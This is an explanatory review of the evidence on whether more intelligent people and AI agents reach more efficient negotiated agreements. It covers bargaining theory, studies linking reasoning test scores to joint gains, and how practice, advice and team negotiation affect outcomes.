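# Whether more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements: the evidence

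## What an efficient agreement is and how ability is measured

Parties who bargain have some interests in common and some opposed. A firm and its supplier both gain if they sign a contract, but each wants terms that favour itself. Such bargains often go worse than they need to because the parties walk away from a deal that would have suited both, haggle until much of the value has gone, or sign terms when other terms would have left both better off.

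Many people assume that as agents become more intelligent, they lose less to impasse (a negotiation that ends without agreement), delay and poor terms. The reasoning is that all the parties would rather avoid this waste, and a cleverer party is better at getting what it wants, so two clever parties should reach a deal that wastes little. The claim covers both people and AI systems, and experimenters have tested parts of it on both. Testing it requires defining waste and measuring intelligence, which are both harder than they look.

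### Surplus and efficiency

The surplus of an agreement is the total value it creates for the parties, compared with no agreement. If a seller would accept as little as $6,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $8,000, a sale at any price between those figures creates a surplus of $2,000, and the price only determines how they split it. Economists call an agreement efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no change to it could make one party better off without making another worse off. Every price between $6,000 and $8,000 is efficient, since a higher one helps the seller and hurts the buyer by the same amount. Bargaining over a fixed total like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is called distributive negotiation. The parties can waste value only by failing to trade or by trading late.

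In integrative negotiation, the parties can increase their combined payoff because they value the issues differently. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to settle a delivery date and a price. Getting the delivery date it wants is worth 80 points to the buyer, and getting the price it wants is worth 40. For the seller, price is worth 80 and delivery 40. If they split both issues evenly, each gets half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60 points, for a total of 120. If the buyer gets the delivery date it wants and the seller gets the price it wants, each gets 80, for a total of 160. Negotiation researchers call this exchange logrolling, where each side gives way on the issue it values less in return for the issue it values more. They call the sum of what the parties get their joint gains, and they often report it as a share of the largest possible sum. The even split earns 120 out of 160, or 75%.

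Joint gains and Pareto efficiency usually rise together, but two deals can have the same joint gains when only one of them is efficient. If the buyer wins both issues outright, it gets 120 points and the seller gets none, for the same total as the even split. The lopsided deal is efficient, since any concession to the seller would leave the buyer with fewer points, but the even split is not, since both sides would do better at 80 each. A study that reports only the percentage of joint gains would score the two deals the same. The discrepancy disappears if the parties can also pay each other money that both value equally, because they could then move from either deal to the 160-point deal and divide the extra.

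When delay reduces the value of an agreement, a pair that searches for the best terms can end up with less than a pair that settles at once for mediocre ones. If a deal retains 90% of its value with each further round of talks, the logrolling deal reached in round three is worth 160 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 129.6 points, which is still more than the 120 points from splitting everything evenly in round one. If it retains only 80% per round, the same deal is worth 102.4 points, less than the even split. The break-even point is about 87%.

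### Mistakes, and what remains without them

The simplest reason a buyer and seller would leave 40 points unclaimed is a mistake. The buyer assumes that the seller cares about delivery as much as the buyer does, the seller assumes that the buyer cares about price as much as the seller does, and neither asks. Intelligence plainly helps here, because working out the other side's priorities from its offers and comparing packages are reasoning problems, and a stronger reasoner should solve them more often. If mistakes were the only source of waste, the claim that more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements would be close to true by definition.

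Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders would fight rather than settle beforehand. War always wastes something, so both sides would be better off reaching the same final settlement without fighting, even if one of them expects to gain more from the war than it loses. Fearon found two explanations persuasive. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a settlement because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He allowed that an indivisible issue could in principle block a deal too, but thought this less compelling, since states can usually add a side payment or link the issue to another.

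Fearon wrote about states, but his logic isn't specific to them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that researchers on artificial agents also sort failures of cooperation into information problems and commitment problems.

### Private information

Private information is anything relevant to the bargain that the other side does not know, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Talking may not reveal it, because a party that answers honestly can get a worse deal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of someone who would happily trade ten oranges for one apple, but has a reason to pretend to want apples less so as to get the apple for five.

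In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) modeled a seller who owns one object and a buyer who wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but only the range and probabilities of the other's possible values, and either can refuse to trade. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and every value within each range is possible, then without an outside subsidy no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

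Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independently drawn and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With full information, the two would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher. That happens half the time, with an average gap of 1/3 between the values, so the expected surplus is 1/6.

When the values are private, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 can pose as one who values it at 0.5, and would then gain what that buyer gains plus 0.1 whenever a trade goes through. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules must give the 0.6 buyer at least that much. Adding up these extra gains from zero to *v* shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2 if every worthwhile trade is to happen, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together must therefore gain at least 1/3 on average,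 but trade creates only 1/6. The missing 1/6 is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

Without a subsidy, the parties have to forgo some worthwhile trades. Under the best possible rules, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the expected surplus is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 available with full information.

An ordinary procedure reaches this ceiling. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the seller asks for two thirds of their value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus 1/12. Suppose the seller values the object at 0.40 and the buyer values it at 0.60. The seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a surplus of 0.20.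 Each chose the best price given what they knew, accepting a lower chance of a deal in return for a better price if they made one.

By one comparison, cleverer traders would gain very little in this setting. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) considers a rule that requires no strategy, in which the price is fixed at 1/2 and the two trade if both are willing. This rule yields an expected surplus of 1/8, or 75% of the full-information surplus. The best possible rules add about nine percentage points, and they require each trader to hold correct beliefs about the other.

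The amount of trade also doesn't rise steadily with the depth of reasoning. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, analysed the same midpoint game with traders who think only a step or two ahead. Traders who treat the other side's price as a random number between 0 and 1 bargain too hard, and two of them reach a deal only 12.5% of the time. Traders who think one step further expect to meet these hard bargainers, so they concede more and trade about 35% of the time. Traders who correctly predict each other's strategies trade 28% of the time. These figures come from a model that relies on one particular guess about how shallow reasoners think, but they are a reason not to assume that each extra step of reasoning makes agreement more likely.

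The theorem does not apply if the highest value the seller could place on the object is below the lowest value the buyer could place on it, because both will always accept any fixed price in between. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that a simple rule also restores full efficiency if each party starts out owning half of the object. Neither knows, when stating their value, whether they will end up buying or selling, so the temptation to overstate it cancels the temptation to understate it. The notes also point out that the theorem assumes neither party can credibly prove what the object is worth to them. Whether greater intelligence would give a party such a proof is an open question.

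*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general progress in AI capability may not remove these bargaining failures, because they come from incentives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) similarly argues that even artificial general intelligence might not avoid costly conflict. It defines conflict as costly when there is another outcome that all the parties prefer, which generalizes Fearon's puzzle.

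### Promises and the prisoner's dilemma

A different kind of waste can occur even when both sides know everything, if they can agree on what to do but cannot bind themselves to do it. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

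| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. It gives the players 2 points in total, while mutual cooperation would give them 6.

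*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that both players in a prisoner's dilemma can see the whole payoff table, so neither has anything left to find out, and adds that a conditional commitment would solve the dilemma. If A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B would do better to cooperate. In commerce, credit cards and consumer protection rules partly serve this purpose. AI agents may have fewer such safeguards. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out, anyone running these agents can start and stop them at will, so they may lack the lasting reputation that helps keep people to their word, and their promises may not be credible.

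Repeated play can sustain cooperation without a contract. Experimenters usually set a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another round follows. At 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Cooperating earns each player 3 points a round, or 12 in expectation. A player who defects at the start gets 5 points, then 1 point in each of an expected three further rounds, for a total of 8. At a continuation probability of 0.25, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting about 5.3. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is better when the continuation probability is above 1/2.

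Above that line cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is defection in every round. Theory alone doesn't determine the outcome, so the players' abilities can affect it. A cooperative player has to look past the 5 points on offer now, keep track of what the other has done, and form a sensible guess about what the other will do next.

### Measuring ability and outcomes

Studies of bargaining mostly define people's cognitive ability by their scores on existing reasoning tests. Raven's matrices ask the test-taker to pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern and require almost no language. The Wonderlic test, which employers use in hiring, has 50 short questions and a 12-minute limit. The SAT is the American university admissions exam, and schooling affects its scores more directly than it affects scores on the other two. People who score high on one such test tend to score high on the others,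 and psychologists call what the tests share general mental ability. Experimenters often recruit university students, whose scores cover a narrow part of the human range, so a weak relationship between ability and efficiency in the laboratory may understate the relationship in the general population.

For language models, the equivalent is capability. Researchers judge it by a model's tier (the small, medium or large version in a developer's range), its generation, or its scores on general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding. Some also compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. All of these measures are rough, because models of different tiers may also have been trained to treat users differently. A model that gives way too easily may do so because of trained agreeableness rather than poor reasoning.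 Human studies have a similar problem, since people who score higher on reasoning tests may also differ in education or patience.

A negotiation also involves at least two parties, each with its own ability. Researchers can relate the outcome to one party's score, the pair's average, the weaker party's score or the gap between the scores, and these can give different answers. Researchers can also study language models in self-play, where copies of one model negotiate with each other, so there is no gap in ability.

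Outcomes need to be measured as carefully as ability, and it is especially important to separate a party's own share from the joint total. In the delivery-and-price example, a buyer who moves from the even split to winning both issues raises its own points from 60 to 120 without raising the total. Similarly, a skilled car buyer who talks the price down from $7,000 to $6,300 gains $700 at the seller's expense. Evidence that able negotiators earn more for themselves therefore doesn't show that able pairs waste less joint value. Able pairs could even waste more, if they use their skill to press the other side for concessions and some of the people they press walk out.

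Measures of efficiency have to include pairs that fail to agree. Suppose ten pairs face the delivery-and-price problem, with no points for an impasse. Eight reach the 160-point deal and two fail to agree, so the average is 128. Another ten pairs all settle, at 136 points each. The second group has created more value, although the first looks perfect if only signed deals are counted. But when the seller values the object more than the buyer does, walking away is the efficient result, as it is for half of all pairs in the uniform 0-to-1 example. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell efficient impasses from inefficient ones. Experimenters can, because they usually assign the values themselves and know which pairs should have traded.

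## Cognitive ability and joint gains in two-party negotiation

Intelligence should be most likely to reduce waste in bargains like the delivery-and-price example, because the parties can miss the better deal just by misjudging each other's priorities.

### How ability could help

Suppose a job applicant and a recruiter are negotiating salary, holidays and the office where the applicant will work. The applicant cares most about holidays and the recruiter about salary, and both prefer the northern office. To get the most out of the contract, they have to learn each other's priorities and remember them as they move from issue to issue. They also have to trade longer holidays for lower pay and notice that they agree about the office.

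In *The Smart Negotiator*, Fulmer and Barry (2004) argued that intelligence should help negotiators gather information, make decisions and choose tactics. They expected intelligent negotiators to learn the other side's interests faster and be less prone to bias, and thought the advantage would be greatest in complex negotiations.

One such bias, the fixed-pie bias, is the belief that the total is fixed. An applicant who assumes that anything good for them must be equally bad for the recruiter has no reason to ask about the recruiter's priorities. Without that information to remember or use in trades, they take the issues one at a time and meet the recruiter halfway on each. Even if both want the same office, the belief can lead them to compromise on a location that neither likes, because each expects the other to resist.

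Once both sides know each other's priorities, finding an efficient agreement can be easy. A typical laboratory task has eight issues with five options each, or 390,625 possible contracts. If points add up across issues, the pair can find the contract with the highest joint score by adding their two scores for each of the 40 options and choosing the option with the highest total on each issue. Finding out the other side's scores is harder, and it isn't obvious that a reasoning test measures the skill this takes. Reasoning should matter more when the parties also have to invent the options and estimate what each is worth.

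### Barry and Friedman's two simulations

Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, studied graduate management students in both kinds of bargaining. They measured ability with the GMAT, the business-school admissions test, which is scored from 200 to 800. The students averaged about 600, compared with about 500 for all test-takers.

In the first study, 184 pairs bargained over the unit price of an industrial commodity. Sellers were told to accept no less than $10 and buyers to pay no more than $35. Ability made no detectable difference to how well people did. The correlation between GMAT score and gain was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers. Higher scorers were also no less influenced by the other side's opening offer.

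That result is almost no evidence about efficiency. Every pair had $25 a unit to divide, and only four pairs failed to settle, so there was very little waste that greater ability could have prevented. The result does suggest that the smarter students weren't better at getting a larger share for themselves.

In the second study, 49 pairs of students played a developer building a shopping mall and a large store that might move in. They negotiated a contract clause about how freely the store could use or sublet its space, writing the terms themselves because there were no listed options or point values. Six pairs reached no agreement. Two doctoral students, trained on what each side needed, rated the other pairs' 43 contracts for their value to the developer, their value to the store, and how fully they served both sides' interests, which Barry and Friedman called integrativeness.

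Barry and Friedman added the two negotiators' GMAT scores together. Across the 38 pairs with complete data, the total had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of joint utility (the sum of the deal's value to the two sides) and 0.50 with ratings of integrativeness. Extraversion and agreeableness had no effect on either. Barry and Friedman concluded that joint gains depend on how the parties handle the problem as well as on how they handle each other.

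The sample had only 38 pairs, though, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.09 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to strong. The raters also had to sort the contracts into a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which ranks the deals against each other but doesn't show how much of the possible value any pair captured. Barry and Friedman acknowledged that the correlations leave out impasses, because only signed contracts were rated.

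### The pair's score and each negotiator's score

The 0.40 describes the pair's average ability, because adding two scores gives the same correlation as averaging them. A correlation for pairs is usually higher than one for individuals. If the partners' scores are unrelated and each matters equally, 0.40 for the pair corresponds to about 0.28 for each negotiator. That would still be strong by the standards of ability research. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century and found a correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance, or 0.22 after statistical corrections.

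A pair's average also hides whether one able negotiator is enough. Barry and Friedman tried to find out by using only the higher score in each pair, which gave correlations of 0.31 with joint utility and 0.40 with integrativeness. They took this as evidence that one party's ability can improve the deal whatever the other party's ability. I.e. a single sharp negotiator could find the trades for both. But pairs with a high top score also tend to have a high total, so this test cannot separate the two explanations. They then divided the students at the median score and compared three kinds of pair:

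| Pair | Number of pairs | Average joint utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both above the median | 8 | 8.94 |
| One above, one below | 18 | 7.97 |
| Both below the median | 12 | 7.50 |

Pairs with two high scorers did significantly better than pairs with one or none. The second high scorer added about twice as much as the first, which suggests that a smart negotiator needs a smart partner to get the most out of the bargain. With only eight pairs in the top group, though, that difference could easily be chance. *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, a meta-analysis of research on teams, found that a team's lowest and highest ability scores were both related to its performance in the laboratory. Unlike teammates, however, negotiators only partly want the same result.

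Unexpectedly, the developer's GMAT score correlated positively with the deal's value to the store (0.50) and negatively with its value to the developer (−0.26), although the second correlation may be due to chance. The store negotiator's score was unrelated to either side's result. Barry and Friedman thought that smarter negotiators understood what their opponents needed and provided it while giving up little themselves, but could not get more for themselves. If so, the extra efficiency did not come from smarter people being better at getting what they wanted, contrary to the usual argument for smarter agents.

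### The wider evidence and a null result

Before 2013, most researchers thought that personal characteristics hardly matter in negotiation. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, traced that view to an early review based on limited data and called it misguided. Their meta-analysis found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits did predict outcomes. The outcome measures included each party's economic gain, the joint gain and how satisfied the negotiators felt. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, still described the empirical results as relatively weak and argued that researchers should pay more attention to the negotiating pair.

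Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects in the field than in the laboratory. This is encouraging given the artificiality of classroom exercises, but field data rarely include what a deal was worth to both sides. For a field study in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, Sharma (2015) had to develop a new rating scale of negotiating effectiveness, and a high rating on such a scale need not reflect joint gains.

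Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, identified four earlier studies of general mental ability in negotiation, including Barry and Friedman's. All four had found a positive relationship with joint gains, though Schlegel and colleagues described it as small. Their own study found no such relationship.

The participants were 130 people, mostly students at a Swiss university, who negotiated a job contract in pairs, one as recruiter and one as employee. The contract had eight issues with five options each. The parties' interests were directly opposed on two issues and coincided on two others, and on the remaining four both could gain by trading concessions. Each person saw only their own points, which the experimenters converted into money. The ability measure was a 20-minute reasoning test with numbers, shapes and words.

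The correlation between a person's reasoning score and the pair's total points was −0.01. Pairs did earn more points together when the recruiter was better at recognizing emotions, as measured by a test in which participants watched 83 short clips of actors and picked the emotion each was expressing. They also earned more when the recruiter scored higher on a test of emotional understanding, meaning knowledge of how emotions relate to situations. The employee's scores on these tests did not predict the joint total.

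These emotion results also need caution, because Schlegel and colleagues ran seven separate regressions on joint gains, each with several predictors, so a few would look significant by chance. Across all participants, the simple correlation between emotion recognition and joint points was only 0.12. When they put recruiters' scores on both emotion tests into one regression, only emotional understanding remained significant. The emotional abilities also overlap with reasoning, since people who did well on the reasoning test tended to do better on both emotion tests. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, 2019) describes emotion recognition as distinct from intelligence but related to it.

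As in the mall negotiation, one party's skill benefited the other. Recruiters who were better at recognizing emotions raised the employee's points but not their own.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains a good part of the disagreement. Schlegel and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 to 199 observations to detect effects of the size they expected, but they had only 64 pairs for the analysis of joint gains, after excluding one that reached no agreement. With 64 pairs, a measured correlation of about zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to roughly 0.2. Barry and Friedman's result is compatible with any true correlation above about 0.1. A true correlation between 0.1 and 0.2 would fit both studies and mean that ability explains no more than about 4% of the variation in joint gains.

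A narrow range of ability could also have hidden an effect, since almost all the participants were students. Schlegel and colleagues doubt this, because scores on their reasoning test varied more than scores on their emotion tests. I don't think this settles it, because comparing the two tests doesn't show how the students' range of ability compares with the general population's. But a narrow range can't easily explain why the two studies differ, because Barry and Friedman's business students were also a select group and their scores still predicted joint gains.

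The contract task wasn't too easy, either. Pairs averaged 9,450 of a possible 13,200 points, or about 72%, which left plenty of room for smarter pairs to do better. The kind of difficulty may matter more than the amount. The contract task gave everyone a list of options with points attached, so the parties mainly lacked knowledge of each other's preferences. In the mall task they also had to think up the terms, and Schlegel and colleagues suggest that this open format gave intelligent negotiators more scope to be creative.

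They offer two other explanations. The GMAT tests skills beyond basic reasoning, such as interpreting graphs and analytical writing, which may themselves be useful to negotiators. Also, one of the earlier studies with a positive result used a points-based format like theirs but had people negotiate several rounds with different partners. Intelligence may help people improve with practice more than it helps them in their first negotiation.

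### What negotiators who create value do

If ability raises joint gains, it should do so by changing what people say and offer. There is much more evidence on which behaviours work than on ability. Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni (2021), in *Negotiation strategy*, pooled 3,899 negotiations from 46 papers. The researchers had measured strategy by coding transcripts or by asking negotiators to describe their own approach, and had defined it by behaviour or by motives, such as concern for the other side's result. All of these measures predicted joint gains about equally well.

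Sharing information is the behaviour most consistently linked to joint gains. Brett, Adair and colleagues compared negotiators from six cultures and noted that earlier research on American pairs had linked joint gains to sharing preferences and priorities and to avoiding the use of power. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues measured five cultural values and norms in the six cultures and reported that only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains.

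Sharing information is risky with someone who might exploit it, and a clever negotiator may see that risk more clearly. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, studied a strategy that requires less trust, making offers that cover several issues at once. An applicant who offers to take a lower salary in exchange for five more days of holiday shows which issue matters more to them without revealing the lowest salary they would accept. If the recruiter rejects this but proposes a different combination, the applicant learns something about the recruiter's priorities too. Reasoning ability seems most likely to help at this stage, when negotiators build and interpret offers, although Yao and colleagues studied strategy, not test scores.

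These findings may not hold everywhere. In the 3,899 negotiations, strategy significantly predicted joint gains only in Western samples, not in East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Brett and her co-authors attribute the difference to current theories and measures, so negotiators elsewhere may create value in ways researchers can't yet measure.

Imai and Gelfand (2010) came closer than most to showing how ability affects behaviour and, through it, joint gains. They tested 124 American and East Asian negotiators a week before the negotiation, then coded the transcripts for runs of exchanges in which the parties shared information useful for finding joint gains. Those runs predicted joint profit. Cultural intelligence, a person's ability to deal with people from other cultures, was the trait that predicted the runs, even after controlling for cognitive ability, emotional intelligence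 and international experience.

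## Experienced negotiators and negotiating teams

Sharing information and offering package deals are habits that people can learn without getting better at reasoning tests, perhaps through practice or a course. A firm can also send three people to a negotiation in the hope that one of them has these habits. If these measures improve efficiency about as much as a higher test score does, intelligence may matter mainly because it helps people learn the habits sooner.

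### What practice teaches

*Experts, amateurs, and refrigerators* (Neale and Northcraft, 1986) compared professional negotiators with amateurs on a novel task, which made it harder for the professionals to rely on knowledge of their own trade. But people who bargain well are more likely to become and remain professional negotiators, so the professionals may have been better before they started. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having the same people negotiate several times and seeing what changes.

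In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, the psychologist Leigh Thompson examined whether people reach better deals for both sides as they gain experience with a task or an opponent. People who had learned to logroll, or trade concessions on issues the two sides value differently, could do it again in a different task. They were much worse at spotting an issue on which both sides want the same thing. Those who improved also set higher aims and judged the other side more accurately.

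Thompson (1992), in *A method for examining learning in negotiation*, found that as people negotiated more, they got better at logrolling but worse at noticing where they and the other side agreed. Full feedback reduced this decline but made no difference to logrolling.

Practice may teach so unevenly because negotiators often can't see their mistakes in the result. A buyer and seller who split delivery and price evenly get 60 points each, and the contract doesn't show them that each could have had 80. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that many negotiators settled for worse deals because they didn't realize that they and the other side wanted the same thing on some issue. This error appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-pie bias, so correcting one may not correct the other.

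Practice could make the error worse if people learn to see everything as something to trade. Suppose the job applicant from the earlier example wants the northern office and wrongly assumes that the recruiter doesn't. The applicant offers to give up three days of holiday for it, and the recruiter, who also wanted the northern office, accepts. The applicant thinks the trade succeeded and will probably try the same thing next time, but the holidays mattered more to the applicant than to the recruiter, so the total value of the deal has fallen.

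Higher aims can raise the pair's total or shift points from one side to the other, depending on how high they are. In the delivery-and-price example, suppose the buyer and the seller each refuse any deal worth less than 70 points. That rules out the even split, at 60 each, so they have to keep looking, and the logrolling deal, at 80 each, satisfies both. If each insists on 90, no deal can satisfy them, because the total never exceeds 160. If only the buyer insists on 90, the seller can concede a quarter of the price issue. The buyer then gets 90 and the seller 60, for a total of 150. An experienced negotiator who aims high may therefore earn more but reduce the pair's total.

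Practice also seems to help less when the tasks differ. *Effects of Experience and Advice on Process and Performance in Negotiations* (Steinel, Abele and De Dreu, 2007) describes the evidence for learning by doing as mixed. In several of Thompson's experiments, joint outcomes rose from one negotiation to the next, but when she and a colleague changed the task each time, participants improved only if they got feedback after every round.

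### A practice round and three tips

Steinel and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 68 pairs of German students negotiated a labour contract or the sale of a castle. Each task had four issues with five options each. Two issues suited logrolling, because one was worth up to 4,000 points to one side and 1,600 to the other, and the second had the values reversed. The other two were purely distributive. A pair that met halfway on everything earned 5,600 points in total, and a pair that logrolled fully earned 8,000.

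One group of pairs negotiated both tasks, with an unrelated number puzzle in between. Another group read a short sheet of advice and negotiated once. A third group negotiated, read the advice, and then negotiated the other task. The sheet gave three tips: don't assume that whatever the other person gets is your loss, ask which item matters most to them, and tell them which matters most to you.

| | Practice only | Advice only | Practice, then advice |
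|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Joint points, first negotiation | 6,200 | 6,590 | 6,250 |
| Joint points, last negotiation | 6,550 | 6,590 (same one) | 7,250 |
| Share of the 2,400 points beyond compromise | 40% | 41% | 69% |
| Minutes taken, last negotiation | 9.5 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy about the other side's priorities | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

An accuracy of 0 means that a negotiator assumed the other side's priorities were the same as their own, and 1 means that the negotiator identified the other side's priorities exactly.

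The pairs with both practice and advice gained 1,000 points between their two negotiations, and they finished in little more than half the time the others took. They therefore avoided the delay that can cancel the value of a better deal, as in the shrinking-value example. According to the coded transcripts, they spent more of their turns asking about priorities and fewer repeating offers or making threats.

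The practice-only pairs gained 350 points, which could be due to chance. They had nearly ideal conditions for learning, since they negotiated again with the same partner, a few minutes later, in a task with the same underlying structure. They also swapped positions, so each person had already held a points schedule much like the one their partner now held. Even so, eight of the 24 pairs exchanged no information about points or priorities in their second negotiation.

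Steinel and colleagues conclude that neither practice nor advice is enough alone, but their data are also consistent with each helping and the two effects simply adding up, with no special benefit from combining them. Practice alone raised scores by 350 points. The 95% confidence interval, worked back from their test of that gain, runs from about −260 to 960, so practice alone might do nothing or almost as much as practice and advice together. Pairs who read the advice before their only negotiation scored about 365 points more than pairs who negotiated for the first time without it. The two gains sum to about 715 points, compared with 1,000 for the combined group, but the combined group's improvement was not significantly larger than the practice-only group's.

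Both members of each pair read the tips, so the experiment can't show what happens when a trained negotiator meets an untrained one. The trained one might raise the pair's total, or might learn the other's priorities and use them to demand more. A company that pays for training probably cares most about its own share, but these results cover only the total.

### Learning by being told, by watching and by doing

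The tips changed how people negotiated. Of the 20 pairs who read them first, 18 exchanged information about points or priorities at least once, compared with 23 of the 48 pairs who started without them. But the pairs who read the tips first did not have significantly higher joint scores. Asking about priorities once may not be enough if the person asking doesn't know how to use the answer.

Steinel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, which two of them helped run, that shows the same thing more clearly. The experimenters asked students to estimate an opponent's points, then gave them the opponent's full points schedule. The students' fixed-pie beliefs weakened, but few students gave them up entirely, even though they only had to read a table correctly. A stronger reasoner should be more likely to do so, although Steinel and colleagues did not report how ability affected the result.

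Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, compared instruction with experience more directly. In their task, two brokers traded rice and wheat, and one stood to profit more from rice and the other from wheat. One group only negotiated. A second group didn't negotiate but read an analysis of how the two brokers could reach the best joint result. A third group negotiated for five minutes, then stopped to read the same analysis and discuss it with their opponents.

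Everyone then rated how closely pairs of terms such as "rice", "wheat" and "compromise" were related, and Van Boven and Thompson used the ratings to map how each person understood the task. People who had only read the analysis showed the least insight into the possible trades, and their maps resembled those of negotiators who had missed the best deal. People who had negotiated before reading it showed the most insight, and their maps resembled those of negotiators who had reached the best deal.

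But the maps measure understanding, which may result from a good deal as much as cause it. Someone who has just traded rice for wheat at a large profit has learned from the trade how the payoffs work. Van Boven and Thompson's comparison of training methods partly avoids this problem because the experimenters decided who read what and when, but it still doesn't show that people with better maps go on to make better deals.

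*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) measured how training affected the deals that pairs reached. Pairs negotiated an employment contract, received one of several kinds of training or none, and then negotiated a different contract. Some read two short accounts of negotiations in which the parties made profitable trades. Others watched a video of a pair reaching the best possible deal in the contract they had just negotiated. Both groups reached higher joint outcomes and made more profitable trades than the untrained pairs, who did not improve significantly between negotiations. Pairs who were taught the principles outright did not differ significantly from any other group, so that training may have helped somewhat or not at all.

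The people who watched the video improved most but were the least able to explain what they had learned. Among the people who compared written accounts, those who described the principles well in an essay also negotiated well, but in the other groups the essays barely predicted performance. Some negotiating skill therefore seems to be tacit, and a test of explicit reasoning may miss it.

The written accounts seem to work because people compare them. Steinel and colleagues describe experiments by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, who argued that people remember what an earlier negotiation was about more easily than how it worked. Someone who once sold a flat to a buyer in no hurry may remember the flat but forget that they got a good price by moving out late. In the experiments, novices read two cases of successful negotiations. Those told to look for what the cases had in common used the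 shared principle in their next negotiation. Reading the cases separately, or not at all, was less effective.

### Teams at the table

Negotiating in teams can add skill without training. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) compared negotiations between two individuals with negotiations in which one or both parties were teams. When at least one party was a team, joint profit was higher, and negotiators exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams also made more profitable trades than individuals and more often discovered that the two sides wanted the same thing, a skill that practice alone didn't improve in Thompson's earlier work.

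A team raised the two sides' total but didn't take a larger share of it than a single opponent did, although both the teams and the individuals believed that a team has an advantage. Skill on one side also helped the other side, as in the mall negotiation and the Swiss job contract.

Thompson and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that teams of friends judged the other side less accurately than teams of strangers and reached fewer deals that made full use of both sides' interests. Friends may avoid contradicting each other, or may focus on keeping the team happy. *Negotiation teamwork* (Peterson and Thompson, 1997) found that when teams had to answer to a supervisor, strangers took a larger share of the joint profit than friends did. Teams of strangers also performed better when they felt more cohesive, and earned more when they felt more cohesive than their opponents. The 1997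 results concern how the two sides divide the joint profit, so a team chosen to win a larger share may not be the one that reaches the most efficient agreement.

A team also has to use what its members know. *Hierarchical Team Structures*, a paper on negotiations between teams, argues that rank inside a team makes members share less information and so reduces joint gains. For example, a junior engineer who knows that early delivery would cost the supplier almost nothing may stay quiet if a senior colleague has already called it impossible. According to a teaching note from IESE, a business school in Spain, poor coordination is one of the biggest problems of negotiating in a team and mostly comes from internal conflict.

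### Whether a team beats its best member

A team might do better than one person because its members combine their ideas, or only because a larger group is more likely to include a skilled negotiator. In the second case, that negotiator would do just as well alone.

Suppose 30% of people would think to ask what the other side cares about, and one such question from anyone at the table is enough to turn the 120-point deal into the 160-point deal. The chance that at least one person asks is 51% (1 − 0.7²) when two individuals negotiate, 76% when a team of three faces an individual, and 88% when two teams of three meet. The average joint total rises from about 140 points to 150 and then 155. Teams reach better deals in this example even though nobody helps a teammate think of anything. Replacing one individual with a team adds more than then replacing the other, which would explain why having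 even one team at the table helps.

To test for more than this, researchers compare real teams with nominal groups, meaning the same number of people working separately. The best result among three people who negotiate alone has the benefit of numbers without any teamwork. A team shows strong synergy if it beats the best individual result in the nominal group, and weak synergy if it beats only the average individual.

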